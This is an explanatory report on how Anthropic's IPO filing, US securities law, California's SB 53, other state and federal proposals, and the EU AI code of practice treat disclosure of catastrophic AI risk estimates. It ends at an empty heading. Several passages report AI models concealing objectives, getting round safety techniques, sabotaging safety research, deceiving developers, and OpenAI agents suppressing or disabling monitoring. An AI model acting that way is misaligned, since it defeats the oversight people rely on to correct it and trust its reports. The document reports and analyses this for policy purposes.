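In the most quoted passage, Anthropic wrote of concerns that advanced AI systems pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" when developed or operated without enough safeguards and oversight, particularly if they are misused, weaponised, replicated or highly autonomous. It attributed the concerns to people "within our organization" and to other researchers, regulators, policymakers and companies in the industry, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Its AI Could Blackmail Humans*.

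Anthropic told investors that some people, including some of its own, worry about the end of humanity, but in the passages that journalists quoted, it did not say whether the company agrees. Zvi Mowshowitz, who read the filing closely, complained that existential risk comes up briefly and "only in the passive voice". He thinks Anthropic played down the danger considerably in order to sound like a normal company. The wording also has a legal advantage. Unlike "we believe the risk is serious", "people have raised concerns" makes no claim about the executives' own views, so it stays true whatever they believe.

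None of these accounts mentions a probability of catastrophe or extinction, and coverage of the two amendments was about money. The press would surely have reported such a probability prominently if it came from Anthropic itself, so the filing very probably doesn't contain one.

Anthropic was more specific about how things could go wrong. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that the company's models write much of its code and increasingly carry out its safety research, so a misaligned model could undermine that research or plant weaknesses in later models. Anthropic also warned that its models have become better at getting round some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result".

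Anthropic's prospectus came closest to describing the size of a disaster in its discussion of insurance. It warned that no single insurer, and possibly not the whole industry, could cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. This warning tells investors that the loss could be enormous but doesn't give its probability.

Anthropic usually described the consequences as harm to its business. For example, it warned that a serious accident at another developer could damage the industry's reputation and lead to sweeping regulation. State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us* (2026) had predicted in September that the company would present extinction as a matter of liability, reputation and regulation. That is reasonable when writing for investors, but most of the people a disaster would harm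 own no shares. *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* (Chakravorti, 2026) argued for a second prospectus about the risks to everyone else.

### What Amodei, Hubinger and Coxon said

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has been much blunter in public. At an Axios event in September 2025, he put the chance that things go "really, really badly" with AI at 25%, without defining that outcome or setting a date for it. Nolan gives Amodei's figure as 10–25% and describes it as the probability that AI destroys humanity. Amodei gave that range in a 2023 podcast interview, but for something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of civilisation, including through people misusing AI. Such a catastrophe could happen without everyone dying, so Nolan's description overstates Amodei's view.

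Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, after three years of training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* quotes him as saying that "Neither company is acting responsibly" and accusing both of "gambling with our lives". He didn't attach a probability to this. According to State of AI, he told The Wall Street Journal that things could be out of control by the end of 2027 in the most aggressive scenarios.

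Evan Hubinger publicly agreed with Coxon the next day and estimated the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10%. He wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and said the company did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. He also said that the risk from current models was low and that his concern was superintelligence, a caveat many headlines left out.

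| Speaker | Position | Event | Probability | Period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, 2025 | Chief executive | Things go "really, really badly" with AI | 25% | None given |
| Hubinger, 2026 | Head of alignment science | AI kills all humans | Above 10% | A decade |
| Coxon, 2026 | Had just resigned | AI gets out of control, in the most aggressive scenarios | None given | By the end of 2027 |

Coxon, Hubinger and Amodei did not give official Anthropic estimates. Coxon had left the company. Hubinger offered the number as his own, but he wrote "we" when describing the belief behind it, which could mean his team, the company or safety researchers in general. Amodei also gave a personal view, but listeners will treat a chief executive's opinion of his company's main product as more than that. Anthropic responded to Coxon's resignation by pointing to its tests for dangerous capabilities and its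 scaling policy.

### When silence misleads an investor

The SEC's risk-factor rule, Item 105 of Regulation S-K, requires a company to describe the material factors that make its shares a speculative or risky investment and explain how each one affects the company or the shares. It doesn't require the company to give probabilities. Another SEC rule requires the company to add any material information needed to keep the required statements from being misleading.

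Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 allows people who buy the shares to sue if the filing contains a material falsehood, or omits a material fact that the company had to state or that readers needed to avoid being misled. Buyers don't have to prove intent to deceive, so this is a much easier claim than one for breach of the duty of oversight in Delaware, where shareholders must show bad faith. The chief executive must sign the filing. Directors and the officers who sign can defend themselves by showing that they investigated reasonably, but the company can't. Congress has given companies some protection from lawsuits over their forecasts, but it doesn't cover initial public offerings.

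Section 11 is unusual because a company can be liable under it for saying nothing about a subject it was required to address. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that investors can't sue over pure omissions under Rule 10b-5(b), part of the SEC's main anti-fraud rule, and contrasted that rule with section 11. Investors can still sue under Rule 10b-5(b) over half-truths, which are statements that mislead because of what the speaker leaves out.

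The omitted fact must still be material. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), shareholders sued a company that had denied three times that it was negotiating a merger. They had sold their shares before it announced one. The Supreme Court held that a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would think it significantly changed the total mix of available information. If the fact concerns an event that may never happen, a court weighs both the event's probability and the size of its effect on the company.

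The Court set no numerical threshold, but a small probability can matter when the possible loss is large. If Anthropic is worth $1.1 trillion, a 0.1% chance of an accident that wipes out its shares is an expected loss of $1.1 billion. That is about twice the $567 million operating loss the company reported for the third quarter.

Human extinction doesn't fit this test well, because it would wipe out every other investment too. A 10% chance of extinction within ten years cuts the expected value of a payment due in ten years by 10%, whichever company owes it. Mowshowitz jokes that Anthropic's shares and bonds would perform identically if AI killed everyone. An investor who believed Hubinger's figure might save less, or refuse on moral grounds to fund the company, but would have little financial reason to buy another company's shares instead. State of AI wrote that competent lawyers could call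 extinction either the most material risk factor ever filed or a category error.

An accident that killed thousands of people and was clearly Claude's fault could ruin Anthropic while leaving most other companies intact, so its probability should interest investors more than the chance of extinction. Neither Amodei's figure nor Hubinger's is an estimate of that probability.

The Supreme Court held in *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015) that an honest opinion isn't a false statement just because it turns out to be wrong. It can still mislead if the company leaves out material facts about how it formed the opinion or what it knew, and those facts conflict with what a reasonable investor would take the opinion to imply. Omnicare, a pharmacy company, had written in its registration statement that it believed its contracts with drug manufacturers were legal, and the government later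 alleged that it had taken kickbacks. Such a statement implies that the company has some basis for its belief, and would mislead investors if its lawyers had advised the opposite.

A company that states an opinion doesn't have to disclose every fact that weighs against it. The Court gave the example of one junior lawyer who doubts that a practice is legal when six senior colleagues have approved it. Investors expect some disagreement behind an opinion, so leaving out the junior lawyer's doubts wouldn't necessarily mislead them.

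### Whether an executive must disclose a personal probability

One can reasonably argue that Amodei's view belonged in the prospectus, and that reporting other people's concerns without his is a half-truth. He knows far more than investors do about Anthropic's unreleased models. An investor who reads only that people inside and outside the company have raised concerns could assume that management considers the danger remote. The words "within our organization" help a little, but they would be true even if the only worried employee were a junior researcher, and an investor might reasonably want to know if the chief executive is worried too.

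The case against liability is stronger on the facts. Amodei's and Hubinger's figures had both appeared in the press before Anthropic published the filing, so they were already part of the total mix of information. A buyer who knew about an omission can't recover damages for it under section 11. Amodei's 25% also covers every developer, and perhaps misuse by governments and criminals. He could consistently hold that estimate and think that Anthropic makes the outcome less likely, as the founders suggested in their letter to prospective shareholders. Some critics doubt that such probabilities mean much.

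Hubinger's figure seems more awkward for Anthropic because he runs the relevant research, unlike the junior lawyer in *Omnicare*. State of AI suggested that underplaying the risk in a filing might expose the company more than being frank, since a senior employee would be contradicting it in public. But a court would have to find a conflict between Hubinger's view and what Anthropic told investors, and there isn't an obvious one. He agreed with Anthropic's published view that the risk from its current models is low. His warning was about systems that don't exist yet, and Anthropic warned in the filing that its safety measures might not keep pace with those.

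The law probably doesn't require Anthropic to disclose either number. But most of the reasons depend on the numbers being public, vague and about the whole industry, and a private estimate for a particular model might be none of these. Suppose the head of safety writes to Amodei that the next model has a 2% chance of causing a disaster that would destroy the company within a year of release. The expected loss would be about $22 billion. If the company then tells investors that it believes its safeguards keep the risk very low, and doesn't mention the memo, the omission resembles leaving out the lawyers' contrary advice in *Omnicare*. Anthropic would probably have to disclose that its safety chief disagreed, although it might not have to give the 2% figure.

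Even full disclosure to investors would do little to protect everyone else. Anthropic's founders hold a share with 50.1% of the vote, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of the seven directors, so people who buy the public shares can't outvote management over a risky release and can only sell. The SEC checks whether a company has told investors what the law requires, not whether its products are safe. It usually publishes its correspondence with a company some weeks after it finishes reviewing a filing, so outsiders may see whether the SEC's staff asked Anthropic for more about catastrophic risk.

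### How other large companies compare

Anthropic's warnings are unusually direct for a large company. For *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) studied the world's 100 most valuable listed companies as of 15 December 2025 and 100 drawn at random from the next 900. They collected 539 public documents, including an annual report from every company, and looked for any acknowledgement of 24 AI risks on a list maintained at MIT. A language model helped screen the documents and classify the relevant passages, and people checked every classification. The researchers also emailed companies to invite corrections, reaching 173 and receiving 16 replies.

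Of the 100 largest companies, 32% acknowledged no AI risks. The estimate for the largest 1,000 was 62%, with a 95% confidence interval of 54% to 70%, which implies about 65% for the companies ranked from 101 to 1,000. Five risks made up more than half of all acknowledgements: discrimination, weapons and cyberattacks, fraud and scams, loss of privacy, and the devaluation of human creativity.

Among companies that develop general-purpose AI, 85% acknowledged discrimination but only 15% acknowledged misalignment. A sample of 200 can't include many such developers, so a few companies could shift these percentages a lot, but the gap is very wide. The sample excludes Anthropic and OpenAI because neither was listed when the researchers drew it.

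In a companion survey, 272 experts judged that 18 of the 24 risks each had a more than 10% chance of causing a catastrophe between 2025 and 2030 under business as usual. A financial loss of $100 billion was enough to count as a catastrophe, so these figures are not comparable with Hubinger's. Almost no company acknowledged dangerous capabilities, such as a model's ability to deceive people or copy itself, although the experts ranked these among the most severe risks.

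A company that doesn't mention a risk in these documents may still be managing it, as Saeri and colleagues accept. An acknowledgement also proves little, because the researchers counted any statement that recognised a risk as existing or relevant. One sentence of boilerplate therefore scored the same as a detailed assessment.

One proposal for companies to report on a standard set of 24 AI risks cites climate reporting as a precedent. After the United Kingdom made listed companies publish their emissions in annual reports, they cut emissions by about 8% relative to European peers. But an auditor can check how many tonnes a company emits, whereas a company could acknowledge all 24 AI risks without estimating how likely any of them is.

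## What United States law requires AI developers to report

Unlike securities law, which protects investors, California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, is meant to protect the public. It requires large AI developers to send a state agency regular summaries of the catastrophic risks they find in their internal use of models. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

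Newsom vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, that aimed to prevent catastrophes from the largest models. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) recounts that he then convened experts to advise on policy. Unlike SB 1047, SB 53 concentrates on disclosure. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wants stricter rules, points out that SB 53 does not require developers to reduce a substantial catastrophic risk they find in a model already on sale.

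### Who must report, and about which risks

The law applies to frontier developers, meaning anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations. A frontier developer counts as large if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. OpenAI and Anthropic far exceed that amount. Smaller frontier developers must also report serious incidents and must not mislead anyone about catastrophic risk, but the state can fine only the large ones.

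A catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work on a model, or its use or release of the model, will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which a model does one of these things:

- gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
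- carries out a cyberattack with no meaningful human oversight, or does something else without oversight that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it
- evades the control of its developer or user

Some of the dangers that safety staff worry about don't fit this definition. The harm from automated research, one of the risks that Anthropic rates, might build up over years without any single incident, so even an alarming estimate of it could fall outside SB 53. The law also sets no numerical threshold for "material", so a developer that thinks a risk is tiny can conclude that it has no catastrophic risk to report.

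### What the state receives

A large developer must publish and follow a framework that describes how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, including those from internal use. When it releases a new model, it must also publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results, and disclose how much outside evaluators were involved. A model that only employees use does not require these disclosures, because the duty begins when the developer makes the model available to outsiders for something other than developing or evaluating it.

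The developer must also send California's Office of Emergency Services, which coordinates disaster response, a summary of "any assessment of catastrophic risk" from internal use of its models. Summaries are due every three months, unless the developer chooses another reasonable schedule and tells the office in writing. An earlier version of the bill would have made these assessments public. Late amendments removed that requirement and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to a California Legislature analysis.

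SB 53 gives the office a much clearer role in handling incident reports than internal-use summaries, according to the full text in AGORA's archive of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The office must review incident reports from developers and, from 2027, produce an anonymised annual report about them. It may also pass them to the legislature, the governor and the federal government. None of these provisions mentions the summaries. Officials can read the summaries, but they have no explicit duty to review them or authority to pass them on, and SB 53 gives them no power to demand the full assessment behind one. The state could therefore hold an alarming summary that nobody with the power to act has seen. The FAA had a similar problem when its head of aviation safety did not know the details of the agency's estimate for the 737 MAX.

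The summaries are also exempt from public-records requests, and the office must limit access to staff who need them. The legislature reasoned that releasing them could threaten public safety. This is plausible, since an assessment might describe how a model gets past its safeguards. Confidentiality may also encourage developers to be more candid. But it prevents outside experts from checking the summaries for weak arguments like the one METR found when it examined Anthropic's employee survey.

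### Deadlines for incidents

A developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. An incident counts if it involves any of the following:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, resulting in death or injury
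- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- a loss of control that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

Only deception can qualify before anyone has suffered harm, and it doesn't count if the developer was running a test designed to provoke it.

The attack on Hugging Face may not have met this definition. It caused no reported deaths or injuries and presumably far less than $1 billion in damage, so it would count only if the agents had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls. An event that OpenAI reported in October comes closer to meeting the definition. Agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press article *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the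 Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

A new risk estimate does not count as an incident, however high it is. If staff estimate a model's yearly risk of catastrophe at 2% the day after the company sends its summary, the state might not learn of it for three months. By that estimate, the chance of a catastrophe in those three months would be about 0.5%. The law does mention written updates "as appropriate", but it doesn't specify when they are appropriate.

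### A 2% estimate reported as "low"

Suppose safety staff at a large developer estimate a 2% chance per year that an internal model will cause a catastrophe as SB 53 defines it. At a constant rate, that is about 10% over five years. In its next summary, the company rates the risk "low" and gives no number.

SB 53's ban on misleading statements is the clause most likely to apply here. It prohibits a frontier developer from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. It covers the confidential summary because it isn't limited to public statements. The ban exempts statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. Requiring both makes SB 53 stricter than Delaware's duty of oversight, under which good faith alone can be a defence.

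Whether "low" is misleading depends on what the developer means by it. If the developer's framework defines "low" as below 0.1% a year, the estimate is at least 20 times the limit for that rating, and the developer has probably broken its own framework too. If the framework defines "low" as below 5%, the rating is accurate. If the framework doesn't define "low", the attorney general would have to argue that ordinary readers don't call a yearly 1-in-50 chance of mass casualties low. That argument seems strong, but the developer could answer that it meant low compared with its other ratings. This gives developers a bad incentive to leave their ratings vague, because defining them creates more legal risk.

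The company's duty also depends on where the 2% came from. If a formal assessment produced it, the company must summarise that assessment and would struggle to justify leaving out the main finding. But if three researchers wrote the figure in a chat, and the formal assessment gave a much lower one, the company could summarise only the formal assessment and might reasonably trust it more. SB 53 doesn't define an assessment or require a named person to sign the summary. It also doesn't specify whose good faith counts when staff know about an estimate but the executive who sends the summary does not.

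No clause obliges the developer to calculate a probability, or to hand over one it already has:

| Duty under SB 53 | Does it apply here? | Must the developer give the 2%? |
|---|---|---|
| Summarise internal-use assessments for the state | Yes, if the 2% came from an assessment | No |
| Make no false or misleading statements | Yes | No, but it may have to explain or change "low" |
| Follow its own framework | Yes | Only if the framework promises numbers |
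| Publish a report when it releases a model | No, because the model is internal | No |
| Report critical safety incidents | No, because nothing has happened yet | No |
| Share anonymous staff reports with directors | Only if an employee files one | Only if the employee included it |

An honest company could comply by writing that its staff see a substantial chance of catastrophe and explaining why. The state would then know to ask more questions, though it still wouldn't know whether the staff meant a 2% chance or a 20% chance.

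The penalty is at most $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the attorney general can sue for it. Four misleading summaries in a year could cost up to $4 million. If the staff are right and the catastrophe would destroy just over $1 billion in property, the expected damage is more than $20 million a year. For a company worth over $1 trillion, the bad publicity from a case would probably matter much more than the penalty.

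SB 53 requires a developer that redacts a document it publishes under the law to keep the unredacted information for five years. That rule doesn't cover an estimate that was never included in the document, or the assessment behind a confidential summary, so this evidence might not be kept.

### Anonymous reports and the board

Employee reports can partly make up for these gaps. Every large developer must have an anonymous reporting process for covered employees, meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. These employees can use it if they believe in good faith that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has violated SB 53. The company must update the employee who made the report each month on its investigation. At least once a quarter, it must share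 the reports and its responses with its officers and directors. If a report accuses an officer or director of wrongdoing, the company doesn't have to share it with that person, but the other officers and directors should still receive it.

Nothing else in SB 53 requires information to reach the board. In the example, a researcher could report that staff had estimated the risk at 2% and that the company had told the state it was "low". The directors should then hear about it within about three months, even if the chief executive doesn't want them to. The law requires sharing "the disclosures and responses", which suggests that directors should see the contents and not just a count of complaints. An executive might still try to satisfy this requirement with a short summary.

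Researchers may not use the channel. A researcher who thinks management rounded an estimate down slightly may not consider this a matter for a formal complaint, and in a small team colleagues may guess who wrote the complaint.

SB 53 also protects covered employees who report such information to the attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over them, or a covered colleague with authority to investigate. Developers may not retaliate against these employees or use contracts to silence them. If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to a dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway for legitimate reasons.

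Journalists and outside evaluators are not on that list. Tomek Korbak said OpenAI dismissed him over the way he communicated with METR. This clause probably wouldn't protect those conversations, whatever the reason for his dismissal. The late amendments also removed protections for contractors. An engineer who trains models but has no role in assessing their risks may not count as a covered employee either. That engineer can still rely on an older California law that protects employees who report violations, but a high risk estimate is not in itself a violation.

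### Filings and enforcement so far

California doesn't appear to have fined or sued any company under SB 53 itself. In February 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law with GPT-5.3-Codex, as Fortune (2026) reported. OpenAI's framework calls for special safeguards when a model reaches a high level of cybersecurity risk. The group said the model had reached that level and that OpenAI had apparently released it without the safeguards against misaligned behaviour. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". Vague wording makes a framework harder to enforce, even though the developer is legally bound to follow it.

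There is no published account of the risk summaries. Cal OES's web page *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* links to a confidential portal where developers can file them, and it lists no filings. This does not show that none were filed, because the law keeps the summaries secret. From 2027, Cal OES must report each year on incidents and the attorney general on employees' reports, but neither has to reveal how many developers sent risk summaries or what ratings they gave. Companies may also redact what they call trade secrets from the incident reports that state leaders see (CalMatters, 2025).

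The attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI's operating company on other grounds on 16 November 2026. The lawsuit alleges a public nuisance and breaches of the state's Unfair Competition Law, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). That law prohibits unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices, so a breach of SB 53 could in principle support a claim, but press accounts of the complaint don't mention such a claim. Bonta does allege that OpenAI misled the public about the safety of its testing, which is similar to the misleading statements that SB 53 bans.

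Bonta may have preferred the older laws because they let him ask for more than a fine. He wants a court to order changes at OpenAI and make it give up profits from the alleged misconduct. The fines he requests are only $2,500 per violation for each defendant. If a court counted each of the roughly 80 incidents in the complaint as one violation, the fines would total about $200,000 per defendant, although it could count violations differently.

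The suit also gives some evidence of what a government can learn by asking. At the end of September, the California Department of Justice announced in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) that it had demanded more information from OpenAI about cybersecurity incidents and risks. According to the complaint, OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. But the state says OpenAI hasn't answered detailed questions about those incidents, the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI* (2026) reported. The complaint describes OpenAI's replies to the state's subpoenas as "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over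 AI Agent Attacks* (2026), which took the quotation from CyberScoop.

OpenAI disputes this account. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reported that a company spokesperson said OpenAI had engaged constructively with the attorney general and was being singled out over a problem that every major lab has identified. No court has ruled on the allegations. The reported dispute is about incidents, and it isn't clear whether the state has asked for any internal estimate of future risk. A subpoena could directly require such an estimate, which SB 53's reporting clauses do not.

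A public interest nonprofit had already sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack on 29 September. It argued that OpenAI knew its agents were out of control and "straightforwardly violated California law" (Atkins, 2026, *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*). A private group can't collect SB 53's penalties, but a lawsuit that reaches discovery may force a company to produce internal documents.

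### What other state laws change

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It shortens the deadline for reporting a safety incident to 72 hours, creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee large developers, and allows penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation, the bill that the legislature passed in 2025 would also have barred developers from releasing models that pose unreasonable catastrophic risks. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating amendments that brought it much closer to SB 53, which has no such ban. The shorter deadline would have helped in a case like the Medicare breach if the breach met the law's definition of a safety incident, but it doesn't apply to estimates of incidents that haven't happened.

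Illinois's SB 315 and California's laws on AI auditors address outside checks, which SB 53 largely leaves to the developer. SB 53 requires a developer to describe how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks, but doesn't assign an outsider to compare a summary with the assessment it summarizes. An auditor with access to both could see the 2% estimate that the emergency office sees only as "low", but might not look for it if the audit covers only whether the company followed its own procedures.

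### Congress and the White House

As of December 2026, Congress doesn't appear to have passed any of the main federal proposals. On 24 September, Democratic Senators Chris Coons and Brian Schatz and Republican Senators Katie Britt and James Lankford introduced a disclosure bill that the Federal Trade Commission would enforce (Gold, 2026, *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*). Their AI Systems Transparency Act would require companies to disclose what data their models collect, how they protect children and adults, and what they do to prevent misuse and dangerous behaviour. Companies would have to update this information when they release or substantially change a model (WGMD, *Senator Coons Joins Bipartisan Effort to Increase AI Transparency*).

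According to the Office of Senator Britt, the same four senators wrote in an earlier letter that the documents developers publish about their models are the closest equivalent to nutrition labels. The comparison suits a list of safeguards better than a risk estimate, because a laboratory can measure the sugar in a food, while an estimate of the chance of a catastrophe depends on the judgement of people who may disagree. Under the bill's reported terms, the public would learn what a company does about danger but not how much danger its staff think remains.

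Reuters reported on 14 September that Senate negotiators, including John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, were debating a different approach, a duty of care that would require developers to show they were taking reasonable precautions. The commerce secretary could request evidence of this and send government auditors to test products. This power could obtain private estimates more easily than a fixed list of disclosures could, since an official could ask for every estimate the staff had made. But the negotiators hadn't settled the terms, including what would count as reasonable, and President Trump suggested that he wouldn't sign new rules for AI.

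Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal also pressed for a vote on their own bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). The top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published a framework for catastrophic AI risks, and a House Democrat drafted a bill to make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers (Law360, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*). In October, Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed that companies disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). That would give the government more information about internal use, for which SB 53 currently relies on confidential summaries.

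A federal law could also weaken California's existing rules, because SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it. In a letter to the Senate in September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 19 other organisations asked for binding standards and mandatory independent audits, and urged Congress not to replace strong state laws with weaker federal ones.

For now, the main federal arrangement is the White House accord of 29 September, signed by leaders of OpenAI, SpaceX, Meta, Anthropic, Nvidia and Google. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* describes it as a voluntary statement of principles that commits the signatories to "robust internal controls". The accord promises a board committee that hears from internal teams and an outside auditor, so it addresses reporting to directors more directly than SB 53 does. However,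 it is one page long and leaves a lot of room for disagreement about what the committee should receive.

A developer could give these promises legal force in California by writing them into its SB 53 framework, since the state can fine a large developer for not following its own framework. It would have little reason to do so, and it could later drop the promises by publishing a revised framework and its reasons for the change. Anthropic already promises to send its risk reports to its board. But it says it handles legal requirements in separate documents, so breaking that promise would not necessarily violate SB 53.

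## What the European Union requires AI developers to report

The European Union's AI Act defines risk by the probability and severity of harm, and it requires developers of the most advanced models to assess that risk. This comes closer to requiring a probability than California's SB 53, which does not require one. Most of the leading developers have signed a code of practice under which they estimate both probability and severity, but the code lets them express these estimates in words instead of numbers.

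### Binding duties and a voluntary code

The Act reserves its strictest duties for general-purpose models with systemic risk. A risk is systemic if it comes specifically from the capabilities of the most advanced models, can spread widely and has a significant impact on the EU market, for example by harming public health or safety. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of SB 53's threshold. The provider must notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, of the model. According to a Commission summary, the provider must also assess and reduce the systemic risks, evaluate the model, report serious incidents and ensure adequate cybersecurity.

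These duties bind every provider, but the Act gives little detail on how to carry them out. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) set out one way in the safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. The Commission had appointed them as independent experts. They wrote on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page that they assumed only about 5 to 15 providers would be subject to these duties. A company that signs the Code can show compliance with the Act by following the Code, although this is not conclusive evidence. A company that doesn't sign must show compliance by other means, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

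The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI as signatories. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that Meta declined to sign, and that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. Meta must still produce risk assessments, though it can choose another format for them.

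Signatories must always assess four risks: loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The chapter sets no minimum number of deaths and doesn't require the harm to come from a single incident. Gradual harm from automated AI research could therefore count under the chapter, but might not under SB 53.

### How a signatory must estimate risk

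For each systemic risk, a signatory must "estimate the probability and severity of harm". The estimate may be quantitative, semi-quantitative or qualitative, and the chapter gives three examples:

| Format | Example in the chapter |
|---|---|
| Score in words | "Moderate" or "critical" |
| Matrix in words | Probability "unlikely", impact "high" |
| Matrix in numbers | A range of percentages and a range of damage in euros |

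A one-word score is the least informative because it merges probability and severity. A 10% chance of ten deaths and a 1 in 100,000 chance of 100,000 deaths both give one expected death, so a developer could call both "moderate", even though a regulator might accept the first risk and refuse the second.

The chapter also requires "at least state-of-the-art risk estimation methods" and defines the state of the art as going beyond best practice. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these developers, could therefore argue that ratings in words will no longer be enough once good numerical methods exist. A developer could answer that the same passage gives "moderate" as an example of an acceptable estimate, and for now that is the better argument.

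Signatories may go ahead with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. For the four named risks, they judge this using tiers, which must be measurable and are based on what a model can do. Including risk estimates in the tiers is optional, so a company can approve a release without comparing a probability with a limit. It must add a safety margin for uncertainty, and the factors it must consider include how accurate similar assessments have been. Anthropic, for example, would have to consider that it later found its February rating for known biological weapons too low.

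The chapter comes closest to requiring numbers on timing. Each signatory must estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier its models have reached so far, and explain its assumptions and uncertainties. The estimate may be a range of dates or a probability distribution. The AI Office could therefore receive a fairly precise forecast of when a dangerous capability will arrive, but only a description in words of how likely that capability is to cause a disaster.

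### The model report

A signatory puts its assessment in a model report, which it normally sends to the AI Office by the time it releases the model. The report must contain:

- the reasons why the risks are acceptable, including the safety margin, and the conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold
- an account of how the company decided to go ahead, and whether outsiders influenced the decision
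- the risk estimates, with a comparison between the risk with safeguards in place and the risk from the model at its full capability
- all evaluation results that help explain the risks, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation
- any available reports from outside evaluators
- a general description of how the company plans to develop the model over the next six months, and how more advanced models may differ

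The comparison should make it harder for a developer to report a low risk estimate without disclosing what it depends on. A developer that thinks the risk is tiny only because its safeguards work must also describe the danger if they don't. But the chapter doesn't require the report to record disagreement among staff, so a company could still hide it by averaging their estimates.

The AI Office gets the report with only the redactions that national security law requires, which is much more than the summary California receives. The public gets at most a shortened version.

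Signatories must normally update the report on their most capable models every six months, or sooner if they have reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined their reasons for calling the risks acceptable. Those grounds include near misses and evidence that the assessment was materially inaccurate. A new internal estimate could therefore be enough to require an update, although it isn't enough under SB 53's incident rules. If safety staff raised their estimate from 0.1% to 2% a month after release, the company would have a strong reason to update its report, though it might object that it had relied on capability tests whose results hadn't changed.

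The deadline for such an update is only "a reasonable amount of time". The company has five business days to send it after final approval under its own procedures, and an executive could delay that approval.

The deadlines for reporting incidents are firmer. A signatory must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that its model was involved, even if it only reasonably suspects that the model caused the breach. OpenAI took much longer to notify Australia about the Medicare breach, but the chapter's deadline covers reports to the AI Office and national authorities, so it wouldn't necessarily have helped the victim.

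The main gap is models that only employees use, because the model report is due when a model goes on the market. Signatories must still run lighter evaluations during development and must not continue developing or using a model whose risks they find unacceptable. They must also describe how they use their released models to build others. The AI Office might learn about an unreleased model only in general terms from these documents, whereas SB 53 covers internal use directly.

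### Outside evaluators

Signatories must also have independent outside evaluators assess a model before release, unless the model is no riskier than one already assessed or the company searched early and found nobody qualified. In the second case, the company must account for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. Evaluators should get enough time, typically at least 20 business days, and access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards.

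The chapter asks these outside evaluators to test the model, but not to check the company's probability estimate or ask staff whether they agree with it. An evaluator who only ran tests would have missed the problem METR found with Anthropic's employee survey. The AI Office may want closer access, since the European Commission's *Call for participants* invites experts to advise on embedded evaluations of these models.

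### What must reach the board

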